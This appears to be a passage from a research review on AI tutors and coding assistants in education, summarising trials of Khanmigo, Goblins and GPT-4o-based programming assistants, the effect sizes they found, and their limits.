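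Schools have also found that students tend not to use AI tutors unless a teacher builds them into the work. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial of Khanmigo, the AI tutor on the Khan Academy practice website. Of the students who had it, 96 per cent tried it, but the median student messaged it on only a third of the days she practised and in only 17 per cent of the sessions in which she made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. The gains were about the same as those from Khan Academy practice without AI.

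In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues found more encouraging delayed-test results when the AI was part of a programme that required students to master each skill. The gains were only marginally significant and were mostly on material students had practised. Barshay reports higher use of Goblins, a mathematics tutor on which Arizona teachers assigned the problems. Half of the 6,000 pupils solved at least two problems a week and later scored 0.11 SD higher than similar pupils who used it less. Use was not randomised, however, so the difference may be because keener pupils did more problems.

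### How old the models are

Many of the programming trials used models that are now several generations old, from Codex in the children's trial to GPT-4o (released in May 2024) in the Trio trial. The Maryland assistant still ran on GPT-4o in autumn 2025, when students could easily have found a stronger model elsewhere, which may be one reason so few used it.

A better model would not necessarily have changed the results, because results have varied widely even between trials using the same model. With GPT-4o, the Middlebury students gained 0.28 SD, the Trio developers lost 0.74 SD, and Maryland reported a loss of 0.37 SD. The trials differed in their tasks, incentives and measurements, which evidently mattered more than the model. On short exercises, even the oldest models could write most of the answers, so a stronger one would have made delegation little easier.

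A few years ago, a student who gave ChatGPT a long project still had to divide it up, paste in the pieces, run the program and work out why it failed. Coding agents now do most of this inside the editor, changing several files, running tests and fixing what fails. A beginner can therefore delegate a whole term project, including the debugging from which Shen and Tamkin's control group seemed to learn. The older trials probably understate the risk to learning in coursework that lasts more than an hour. They may also understate the benefits, because stronger models make fewer mistakes in their explanations.

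None of the ten comparisons with programming learners in the previous section tested an agent of this kind. Students in Balepur and colleagues' study used one, but no group worked without AI, so the study cannot show whether agents help or hurt beginners overall.

AI can also support programming practice without writing any of the code. *AI works in education when it makes learning harder not easier*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes a system that used signals from each student's work to choose the next practice problem. This appears to be the system tested in a high school Python course trial that Contractor and Reyes cite as Chung and colleagues (2026). Both groups in that trial had an AI tutor, but only one group's problems adapted to the student. Students with adaptive problems scored 0.15 SD higher on a handwritten final exam, and those with no programming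 experience gained most. The adaptive group spent longer on problems and made more attempts, but did not complete more of them.

That exam was on paper, as was the one at the University of Toronto Mississauga. Such exams show what a student can write alone, which most of the trials were designed to measure. They are weaker evidence of whether the student can describe a program precisely to an agent, read what it produces and notice a mistake. Shen and Tamkin's quiz came closer to testing the last two skills, and Sankaranarayanan's repair task tested them in a program the learner already had.

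Control groups have also changed. The trial of Codex with children took place before chatbots such as ChatGPT were widely used, so its control group probably had no similar tool. At Maryland, students in every class could use a private chatbot at any time. A trial there can measure the effect of adding another assistant, but not what the students would have learned without AI.
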